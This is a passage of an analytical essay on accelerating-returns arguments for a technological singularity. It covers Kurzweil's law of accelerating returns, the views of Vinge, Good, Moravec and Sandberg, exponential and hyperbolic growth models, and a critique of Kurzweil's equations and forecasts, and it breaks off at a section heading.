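# Accelerating-returns arguments for the technological singularity and post-biological minds

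## What the arguments claim and what "singularity" means

Accelerating-returns arguments combine two claims about the future of technology and the human mind. The first claim is that technological progress speeds itself up, and that within decades it will move faster than unaided people can follow. Writers usually call the outcome the technological singularity, a change so fast or so deep that human affairs as we know them could not continue. The second claim is that minds can run on something other than living tissue, and that it would be good if they did. Such minds are called post-biological, whether they began as machines or as people. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec are the best-known advocates of both claims.

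### Seven premises

The two claims break down into seven premises. A reader can accept some of them and reject others.

1. Progress accelerates because each stage supplies tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so a better computer shortens the work of making a still better one. Kurzweil gave this as the main reason for acceleration in a published exchange with the philosopher Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). His name for the general principle is the law of accelerating returns, and he counts biological evolution as an earlier stretch of the same process.
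2. When one technology reaches its limit, another takes over. Kurzweil uses the word "paradigm" for a single technical approach to a task, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Every paradigm gives out eventually. Engineers then switch to a different approach and growth goes on.
3. Computing therefore reaches the capacity of the human brain, and the software follows. There are really two predictions here, and they rest on different evidence. The hardware prediction extends a trend in computing power. For the software Kurzweil looks largely to neuroscience: in 2002 he thought it conservative to expect that researchers would fully reverse-engineer the brain by 2029.
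4. Machines beyond human level then drive progress faster than people can follow. Once machines do the inventing, the pace of invention no longer depends on how fast a human being can think.
5. A mind depends on how its parts are organised, not on their material. Philosophers call this substrate independence.
6. A person can move to a new medium and survive. The usual proposal is uploading: engineers scan a particular brain, build a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would, and the person carries on in the model. This goes further than premise 5, because the model could have a mind and still be somebody else.
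7. Such a change would be good. This is a value judgement, and the other six premises do not settle it.

Premises 1 to 4 make up the claim about speed, and premises 5 to 7 the claim about minds. The two claims are more independent than they look. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend the possibility of runaway machine intelligence but do not assume that intelligent machines would be conscious. They point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world, and give chess programs as a small example of goal-directed behaviour without consciousness. So premise 4 could be true and premise 5 false. It could also be true that a mind can run on silicon, but that progress is so slow that nobody builds the necessary computer for a thousand years.

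The two halves are linked because, if machines are about to outpace biological brains, people who want a part in what follows have a practical reason to stop depending on their own.

### Exponential growth, doubling time and the S-curve

Premises 1 to 3 are about the shapes of curves. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same factor in each unit of time, so its doubling time is fixed. If it starts at X₀ and doubles every D years, its size after t years is X₀ × 2^(t/D). A quantity that grows 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one that grows 41% a year doubles in about two.

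An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts the same way and then levels off at a limit. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg writes the equation as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the quantity, X′ its rate of growth, K the limit and r a constant. While X is much smaller than K, K − X hardly changes and X grows almost exponentially. As X approaches K, K − X shrinks towards zero and so does the rate of growth.

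Here are three quantities that start at 1. The first gains one unit a year, the second doubles every year, and the third follows an S-curve that also doubles every year at first but has a limit of 1,000.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | 970 |

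At year five the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 3%, which measurement error could easily hide. By year fifteen the exponential is more than thirty times higher. A run of exponential data is therefore weak evidence that no limit lies ahead, which is why premise 2 matters so much. Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm reaches a limit, but claims that a new one with a higher limit starts in time to keep overall growth exponential.

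Kurzweil also speaks of the "knee of the curve", the point where slow growth turns explosive. An exponential has no such point, because it rises by the same factor in every doubling time. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart, so an apparent knee isn't evidence that the present moment is special. In a plot of the first ten years of the table, the bend appears near year eight, but it moves to about year twelve if the plot covers fifteen years.

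Nothing in the table becomes infinite at any date, but mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function breaks down, often by going to infinity, as 1/x does at x = 0. Sandberg complains that the name has led people to assume the futurists mean an infinity, and so to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to spread the term, explained it differently in a conference talk (Vinge 2005). He described a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, which doesn't require anything to be infinite. In physics, he said, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

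### How the word came into use

The first known use of "singularity" in this setting is second-hand. John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of computing, died in 1957. In a memorial essay, *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark shouldn't be read as a worked-out theory. Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines in that sentence, and he gives no cause for the break beyond acceleration itself. The remark also comes straight after a worry of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

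The idea about machines developed separately, without the word "singularity". Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) includes this line in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) described how this might happen. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending more money to build one with that of a baby, and a little more to build one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. An "explosive development in science" would follow.

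A tighter and widely quoted version comes from Good (1966). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Sandberg's quotation of the passage stops before that proviso, which makes Good sound much less concerned than he was. Good still supported building such a machine, and his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one early.

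Most of Good's short argument follows from the definition. Its weak spot is the step from "could design better machines" to an explosion. If each machine improves on the last by a smaller margin, the improvements dwindle and there is no explosion. Good did not estimate how large each improvement would be or how long each round would take. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

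Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) introduced the second claim. As its title suggests, the book argues that intelligent machines are humanity's offspring, and that people should be as content to see them inherit the future as parents are with ordinary children. Moravec projected computing power forward and expected supercomputers to match the human brain by about 2010. He also described how people might transfer their minds into machines to keep up with these descendants.

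Vinge named the expected break the "technological singularity", a term he later recalled first using on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his short piece in *Omni* magazine from January 1983, where he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. Part of his evidence came from his work as a novelist. Writing about the far future requires imagining what its inhabitants would do, and no novelist can do that for minds much better than their own. Vinge wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

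Ten years on he turned this into a full argument. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He saw four routes:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence
- large networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman
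- biological improvement of the human intellect

Three of the four depend on better hardware, and he based his date largely on the hardware trend. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued by analogy that change would be rapid. Natural selection solves problems by trial in the world over generations. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a similar gap between themselves and people. Vinge also distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a strongly superhuman one, which is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of thinking at dog level would ever add up to one human insight. Much of the strangeness he expected depends on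 strongly superhuman minds, and he admitted he had only analogies to offer about them.

Vinge acknowledged that his prediction could fail. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. The philosophers who deny that machines can think might also be right. If the prediction was failing, he suggested, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. But he thought that if a singularity was possible, it would happen, because any country or company that held back would give its rivals an advantage.

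Vinge also reaches the second claim in the essay, though far less cheerfully than Moravec. He reported general agreement at a 1992 workshop of computer scientists that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. He then asked what happens to a self when its parts can be copied and merged. Immortality also troubled him, because a mind that never grew would seem like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might feel little kinship with the person it once was. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, so he can't be counted as an unqualified supporter of premise 7.

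Kurzweil's argument centres on acceleration itself. He set out the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded on it in a 2001 essay. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He treats the creation of superhuman intelligence as one milestone on a curve that was rising long before computers existed, whereas Vinge considers it the essence of the singularity and thinks that without it there would only be a glut of new technology.

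### Four senses of the word

By the 2000s, "singularity" had several meanings. Sandberg counted nine in the literature, which fall mostly into four broad senses.

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | Content | People or groups he names | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart | Accelerating change |
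| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the making of better technology | Flake | Accelerating change |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces smarter-than-human minds | Singularity Institute | Intelligence explosion |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody today can predict what comes after | Vinge | Prediction horizon |
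| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | Rapid phase change |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings instability and then a crisis | Sornette, West | Rapid phase change |
| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-curve passes from speeding up to slowing down | Extropian FAQ, Modis | Rapid phase change |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any | None of the four |

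Accelerating change is a claim about rates, and it requires neither a superhuman machine nor a special moment. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, which fits this sense and perhaps no other. An intelligence explosion is the claim that applying intelligence to making intelligence causes runaway growth in intelligence. A prediction horizon is a limit on what a particular observer knows at a particular date. A rapid phase change is a historically brief passage from one lasting condition to another, whatever its cause or the shape of the curve.

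Two people can both predict "the singularity" and expect opposite things of the growth rate, because in the inflexion-point sense the word is a forecast that acceleration will end. Sandberg also describes a "linear takeover" in which nothing accelerates at all. If human ability stays at 100 and machine ability starts at 10 and rises by 5 a year, the machines draw level in year 18. This would look sudden despite the steady rise, because observers notice differences near the human level far more readily than differences well below it.

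In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then called the Singularity Institute), which he co-founded, Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. Readers usually associate them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, respectively. Yudkowsky argued that the schools conflict. The strong form of Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves and is therefore predictable. This is incompatible with the view that the arrival of smarter minds makes the future unknowable, or that it breaks the curve. Yet Kurzweil extends his curves past the date when he expects machines to overtake people.

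Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Singularity Institute, accepted one sense of "singularity" without accepting another. It expected an intelligence explosion and saw its job as making the consequences good. It did not claim to know when the explosion would come, and it suspected that AI was a software problem awaiting new insight, "not a hardware problem that will fall to Moore's Law", the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip. It therefore agreed with Good but came close to rejecting the hardware route in premise 3.

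More had made similar distinctions in his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, where he gave three definitions of the singularity. The first is a wall, or horizon, past which nobody can say anything useful. He noted that this horizon may move outward as people advance towards it, rather than sit at a fixed date. The second, which he called Moravec's Singularity, is that superintelligent AI follows immediately on human-level AI and leaves humans behind unless the machines choose to upload them. The third is a surge, in which progress keeps accelerating without ever approaching an infinite rate, and people move from a human to a posthuman condition in stages, some further along than others. He expected the surge, and his best guess was that it would come around the middle of this century. He rejected an instantaneous singularity, and also one in which people play no part once a self-improving AI exists.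 In Vinge's later terms, he expected a soft takeoff, which lasts years, rather than a hard one, which might take less than a hundred hours.

Kurzweil agreed with him that the singularity would be a surge rather than a wall. A wall, he replied, would imply infinite change, whereas exponential growth stays finite and only looks infinite to someone who can't keep up. He added that people will merge with their technology and so become able to understand changes that would baffle them today. At every moment, he said, someone will be able to comprehend the changes, though it may be a superintelligence. This answers the problem of Vinge's prediction horizon only for people who change in this way. Kurzweil's confidence that "we" will follow events therefore already depends on the second claim, that a human mind can become something other than a biological brain and still be one of us.

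## The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that most forecasters wrongly assume that the recent pace of change will continue. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view, and he thinks people hold it because a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line. His example is a Nobel laureate who told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at the pace at the time, but he thought the pace was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 25 years.

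The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's explanation of why the pace of change should rise. It starts with biological evolution, in which the methods produced at one stage are used to create the next. DNA gave early life a way to record what had worked, which made later experiments faster. The body plans of the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, allowed later evolution to modify organs such as the brain. The gaps between major steps shrank accordingly. The first cells took billions of years, the Cambrian changes tens of millions, early humanoids millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands.

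Kurzweil considers technology a literal continuation of biological evolution. Other animals make tools, but people keep a record of each stage and use the tools from one stage to make those of the next. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000, a major shift took a century or two, and by 2001, he claimed, only a few years. The World Wide Web, for example, had not existed a decade earlier.

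Kurzweil then adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more money and effort into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. In the last step of his argument, a new paradigm replaces each one that is exhausted.

### Whether technology evolves in the sense the argument needs

Biological evolution works by variation and selection, without foresight, while engineers plan, borrow from unrelated fields and drop bad designs before anyone builds them. These differences would tend to make technology advance faster, so they do little to weaken the argument. The argument depends on the output of a process speeding up the process itself, as happens in computing. Kurzweil noted in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand,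 whereas computers now work out many details of their successors. But this feedback is a fact about computer design, and would exist even if life had never evolved at an accelerating rate.

The biological part is weaker evidence. Kurzweil says that evolution increases "order", which the 2004 piece defines as information that fits a purpose. For an organism the purpose is survival, and for a program that trades shares it is making money. Doubling the size of a file adds no order, and a simple theory can have more order than a complicated one. The definition is reasonable, but Kurzweil gives no unit for measuring order, so nobody can check whether it has grown exponentially since the first cells.

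Kurzweil's remaining evidence is the shrinking gaps between milestones, and his milestones all lie on the evolutionary line that leads to us. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as our ancestors have, and a list of milestones along their line would hardly show the same acceleration. Even on our own line, one part of the process levelled off. In a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil said that the Cambrian body plans became a "mature technology" that needed no further development. The acceleration continues only if the observer switches from body plans to brains.

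Sandberg adds that such lists call for caution because people have more data about recent times and events close to them seem more dramatic. He also reports a dispute over a list that the forecaster Theodore Modis had collected from several sources. Kurzweil re-plotted it and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade, but Modis had fitted a very large S-curve to the same events and put the present about halfway up.

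The claim can be made without the biology, keeping the feedback. It then covers only technologies that help make their own successors, and someone has to show case by case that a technology does this.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure, the best known in the argument, comes from doubling the rate of progress every decade. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

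Suppose the rate of progress is one year per calendar year in 2000 and doubles every decade. It reaches 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020, and 1,024 by 2100. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress. This overstates the total because the rate is lower until the decade ends. If the rate rises continuously, the total is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) from t = 0 to t = 100, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

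| Rate used for each decade | Progress, 2000–2100 | Calendar time for the first 100 years of progress | Progress, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rate | 10,230 years | 34 years | 10 years |
| Continuous growth | 14,800 years | 30 years | 14 years |
| Closing rate | 20,460 years | 25 years | 20 years |

The closing-rate row also reproduces the 25 years that Kurzweil gave in answer to the Nobel laureate. It matches the 20 years of progress he gave in 2004 and 2005 for the whole twentieth century (in 2001 he had said 25). His claim that this century will see about a thousand times as much change as the last doesn't depend on how progress is counted, because ten doublings make a factor of 1,024 in every row.

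Another of Kurzweil's illustrations has misled at least one critic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the same amount again only seven. *Appendix L*, a page on the historian Michael Bess's website, treats the consequences as absurd. After fifteen cycles, about 27 years from the start, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into roughly eight hours. These figures match a series that begins at fourteen years and halves every time, which would fit endless progress into 28 years. A rate of progress that doubles every decade would not do this. With continuous growth, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth takes about eleven months. The objection therefore does not apply to the law as Kurzweil states it, although his figures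 of fourteen and seven make the misreading easy.

A more serious problem is that nobody has measured a "year of progress". The total is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, the century would contain about 900 years of progress rather than 14,800.

### Five computing paradigms and a sixth

In computing, accelerating returns can be measured as calculations per second for a fixed sum of money. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and sorted them into five paradigms. The first four were electromechanical calculators, used in the 1890 US census; relays, used in a wartime codebreaking machine; vacuum tubes, used in the computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election; and transistors, used in the machines of the first space launches. The fifth was integrated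 circuits, the only paradigm that Moore's law describes.

A plain exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but Kurzweil's plot of computing power per dollar curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He took the curve as evidence for the second feedback.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. In the sixth paradigm of computing, circuits would be built in three dimensions, as they are in the brain. In 2001 he favoured carbon nanotubes for this, and also listed three-dimensional silicon, optical, DNA and quantum computing.

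Kurzweil argues that a successor to a technology arrives in time because people see the technology's limits coming. Pressure to find an alternative builds and research money shifts toward it, so the successor already works in some niche by the time the older approach nears its limit. His best example is the vacuum tube. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. He finds the same pattern outside processors. Magnetic storage improved exponentially with little help from shrinking transistors, and his charts of communications show small S-curves inside the longer trend.

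This explains why people look for a successor, but it doesn't show that one is physically possible or that it will arrive, at a price buyers will pay, before the old approach stops improving. Kurzweil's evidence for that is the record of four successful transitions in computing. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of another success after an unbroken run, gives a 5/6 chance that the next transition succeeds and a 1/2 chance that the next five all do. Even these estimates are generous, because Kurzweil picked computing after the transitions had happened and would not have charted a technology whose successor never came.

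For a cascade of S-curves to sustain exponential growth, each new paradigm must also raise the ceiling by about the same factor as the last, over about the same length of time. If every paradigm raises the ceiling a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and lasts twenty years, overall growth is exponential with a doubling time of two years. If each paradigm lasts longer than the one before, growth slows. If the ceilings rise by smaller and smaller factors, the cascade can bend into one big S-curve. For the growth rate itself to keep rising, each paradigm must raise the ceiling by a larger factor than the last or take less time.

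### The objection from resources

Critics argue that exponential growth in technology must end, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat when they run out of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources. One is its own growing order, since each stage supplies better tools for the next. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, which supplies new options. In biology these come from mutations and changing environments, and in technology from human ingenuity and changing markets. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only so much intelligence, but based on his models he does not expect growth to reach that limit this century.

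Kurzweil's position on ultimate limits is fairly well supported. Sandberg notes that growth in anything that needs material resources must eventually slow, even with space colonisation. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows that. But knowledge needs very little material. The physical bound on information for a system of one kilogram and one metre is about 10⁴³ bits. Sandberg suggests that knowledge may instead be limited by the number of useful facts in the universe. Discoveries would then get harder as fewer remained, and knowledge would follow an S-curve.

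The reply's weak point is that chips require factories, electricity and money as well as tools and ingenuity, and the second feedback depends on growing amounts of money. Spending on computing can grow faster than the economy for a long time, but not forever, because it would eventually have to exceed the economy itself.

### The model and its solution

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. It has three quantities that change over time: V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computation. It makes three assumptions:

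- V = c₁W, so computing power per unit of cost is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = c₂NV, so knowledge accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computation, which is spending multiplied by power per unit of cost.
- N = N₀e^(at), so spending grows exponentially at a fixed rate a.

Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects and do not merely add up.

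If spending is constant, the model gives ordinary exponential growth, because knowledge rises at a rate proportional to itself and V rises with it. Kurzweil calls this "a regular Moore's Law".

Growing spending changes the result. Substituting the first and third assumptions into the second gives dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W, where k stands for c₁c₂N₀. Dividing both sides by W shows that the proportional growth rate of knowledge is k·e^(at), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating from time 0, when knowledge is W₀, gives

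W = W₀ · exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, and so is V = c₁W. Its doubling time is ln 2/(k·e^(at)), so the doubling time halves whenever spending doubles.

Kurzweil's essay gives the solution as V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), which he calls a double exponential. But the exponents multiply, so the expression reduces to a constant times exp(C·t²). Sandberg repeats both this form and the label in his survey. The growth rate of exp(C·t²) is 2Ct, which rises linearly. If a true double exponential and a quantity following the printed formula both grow at 10% a year in year 10 and 20% in year 20, then in year 40 the double exponential grows at 80% and the other at 40%.

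The assumptions still imply a double exponential despite the slip. The slip also does not affect the curve Kurzweil drew through his data, because he fitted it separately.

### The fitted formula

For the twentieth-century machines Kurzweil gives a formula equivalent to

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

This is a double exponential because the number of calculations is 10 raised to a power containing a term that grows 3.4-fold every century. The slope of the curve determines the doubling time.

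| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 years |

The row for 2026 is an extrapolation. It also depends on a change of unit, because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume a simpler kind of calculation, suited to neural networks, that he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper. He estimated that this saving equalled about six years of progress.

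The essay's four milestone dates all come from the formula. Computing power equal to Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain would cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037. The power of ten billion brains would cost $1,000 in 2049 and one cent in 2059.

His formula also requires whatever follows the integrated circuit to deliver a larger gain in 50 years than all five paradigms, including the integrated circuit, delivered in the previous 100. The curve rises by a factor of about 10^14 between 1900 and 2000, and by about 10^17 between 2000 and 2050.

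The formula does not fit the model. The model makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending, and in the formula that rate rises 3.4-fold over a century. If the model were right, spending on computation would have grown only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, or about 1.2% a year. It clearly grew far more, since the century began with census tabulators and ended with a computer in most American offices. Either knowledge responds much more weakly to spending than the model assumes, or something else was driving its growth. An obvious candidate is people, who did most of the designing in those years but are not represented in the model.

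Sandberg questions the spending term for a different reason. In the model, N grows at its own steady rate regardless of knowledge. He argues that N should rise with W, because better technology makes the economy richer and a richer economy can spend more on computing. Kurzweil's own argument also requires this. In his second feedback, people devote more resources to a technology because it has become more effective, but his equations omit that causal link. Sandberg points out that including it changes the kind of growth, so that knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, a result Kurzweil thought too implausible to accept. Kurzweil's prose therefore describes a stronger feedback than his equations contain, while the twentieth-century data point to a weaker one.

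### What Kurzweil kept and changed in 2024

Kurzweil keeps the evolutionary framing in the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*. He again describes six epochs of the universe, each of which grows out of the information processing of the one before. He places people in the fourth, in which brains create technology, and expects the two to merge in the fifth. He still expects new technologies to take over when transistors reach their physical limits, and he keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045.

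Kurzweil's statement of the law has become narrower. In 2001 it covered "all of technology" and any true evolutionary process. In the new introduction, he says that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. He still credits the law with improving a very wide range of measures of human well-being.

Kurzweil's main curve has also changed shape. His 2001 chart bent upwards on a logarithmic scale, but the new one, which runs from 1939 to 2023, shows what he describes as a roughly straight line, meaning plain exponential growth. His other figures are consistent with this. In 2023 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, or one doubling every sixteen months, which is also the figure he gives. It bought about 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959, or one doubling every nineteen months. Under his old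 formula, the doubling time would have fallen from 24 months to 11 between 1959 and 2023.

The difference matters for his timetable. Increasing the computing power that $1,000 buys from one human brain to ten billion takes about 33 doublings, however much computing a single brain needs. Under the 2001 formula, these doublings take 26 years, from 2023 to 2049. At a steady sixteen months per doubling, they would take 44 years.

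## Which kinds of growth run to infinity

Progress accelerates in both Kurzweil's equations and Sandberg's variant of them, but knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date only in Sandberg's. Whether an accelerating model has such a finite-time singularity depends on how strongly the growing quantity feeds back on its own growth and how long each round of feedback takes.

### The power-law equation

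Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent models of AI improving AI usually describe the feedback with a power law:

dA/dt = k·A^r

A is the quantity that grows, such as the efficiency of AI systems. Its growth per unit of time is dA/dt, k is a constant, and r sets the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, A gains the same amount every year. If r is ½, A grows with the square of time, so each year adds more than the last, but growth is slower than exponential. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the solution is

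A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(r−1)), where T = 1/((r − 1)·k·A₀^(r−1)).

The denominator reaches zero at time T, so A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth.

Doubling times make the reason easier to see. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years. When r is 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last, but the total is still finite, about 15 times the length of the first doubling. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and the total has no limit.

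Economists have a standard way to get an r above 1. In a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to L^λ·A^(1−β), where L is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research and A is their efficiency, then L is proportional to A, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. The model therefore has a singularity if λ is larger than β, which is an empirical question.

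### The general test

The feedback need not follow a power law. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that stays positive. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time to climb from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If the integral converges to a finite value, the model has a singularity at T. If it diverges, A is finite at every date.

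If f(A) = A·log A and A starts above 1, growth is double exponential but there is no singularity, because the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but without limit. The relative growth rate is proportional to log A, so the tenth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as long. The total time for all the doublings is therefore infinite, because the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum.

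Slightly faster growth is enough to restore the singularity. If f(A) is A·(log A)², successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ¼, 1/9, …, which have a finite sum, so A reaches infinity in finite time.

### Moravec's equations and Kurzweil's reply

Moravec (1999) came across this boundary by experimenting. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* uses W for the world's knowledge and V for computing power. He first assumed that V = e^W, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. This gives an ordinary Moore's law when people do research at a steady pace, and a singularity when computers do the research.

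He considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and he weakened it step by step. The singularity disappeared only at V = W. It returned when he tried V = W², which evidently surprised him. The squared version is plausible, since it requires only that the number of computers and the power of each one both grow in proportion to knowledge.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tidied this up. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, started the quantity x at 1, and obtained

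x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1 and a singularity at t = 1. An exponent of 1.001 means n = 1,000 and a singularity at t = 1,000. As the exponent falls towards 1 the date recedes, but it never goes away until the exponent is exactly 1, where the curve becomes e^t. He also tried x·(1 + log x), which gave a double exponential and no singularity.

In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Ord describes, Kurzweil defended that last kind of equation, in which knowledge k grows at a rate proportional to k·log k. He thought the long-run data already showed double exponential growth, and he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

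If the number of researchers grows with k, and each researcher's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number, multiplying the two gives k·log k. Ord finds this plausible, but warns that growth can easily leave the narrow zone between an exponential and a singularity if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work.

The argument from a finite world is weaker, because it rules out Kurzweil's own double exponential as well as the hyperbola. Both curves eventually pass every finite limit, though the double exponential does so later, so no physical quantity can follow either one indefinitely. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue in *The singularity as a phase transition* that Kurzweil rejected hyperbolic growth because he misread what it implies. A hyperbola can describe a trend well for a long time and then stop doing so before the date at which it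 reaches infinity. They fitted curves to six long records of computing speed, storage and bandwidth, and found that a hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential more often than not.

To see how much such fits can show, I compare Moravec's formula for n = 10 with a plain exponential and a double exponential in the table. For the double exponential I use growth of x·(1 + 0.1·log x), so all three curves start at 1 with the same growth rate.

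| Time | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 9.15 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 148 | 657 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 2.2 million | 10 billion |
| 10 | 22,026 | 29 million | infinite |

At time 1 the hyperbola is 5.5% above the exponential and only 0.2% above the double exponential. No record of technological progress is nearly accurate enough to show the smaller gap. By time 5, halfway to the singularity, the hyperbola is seven times as high as the exponential but still less than twice as high as the double exponential. Early data aren't enough to distinguish these curves, so choosing between them requires an account of what causes the growth.

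### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

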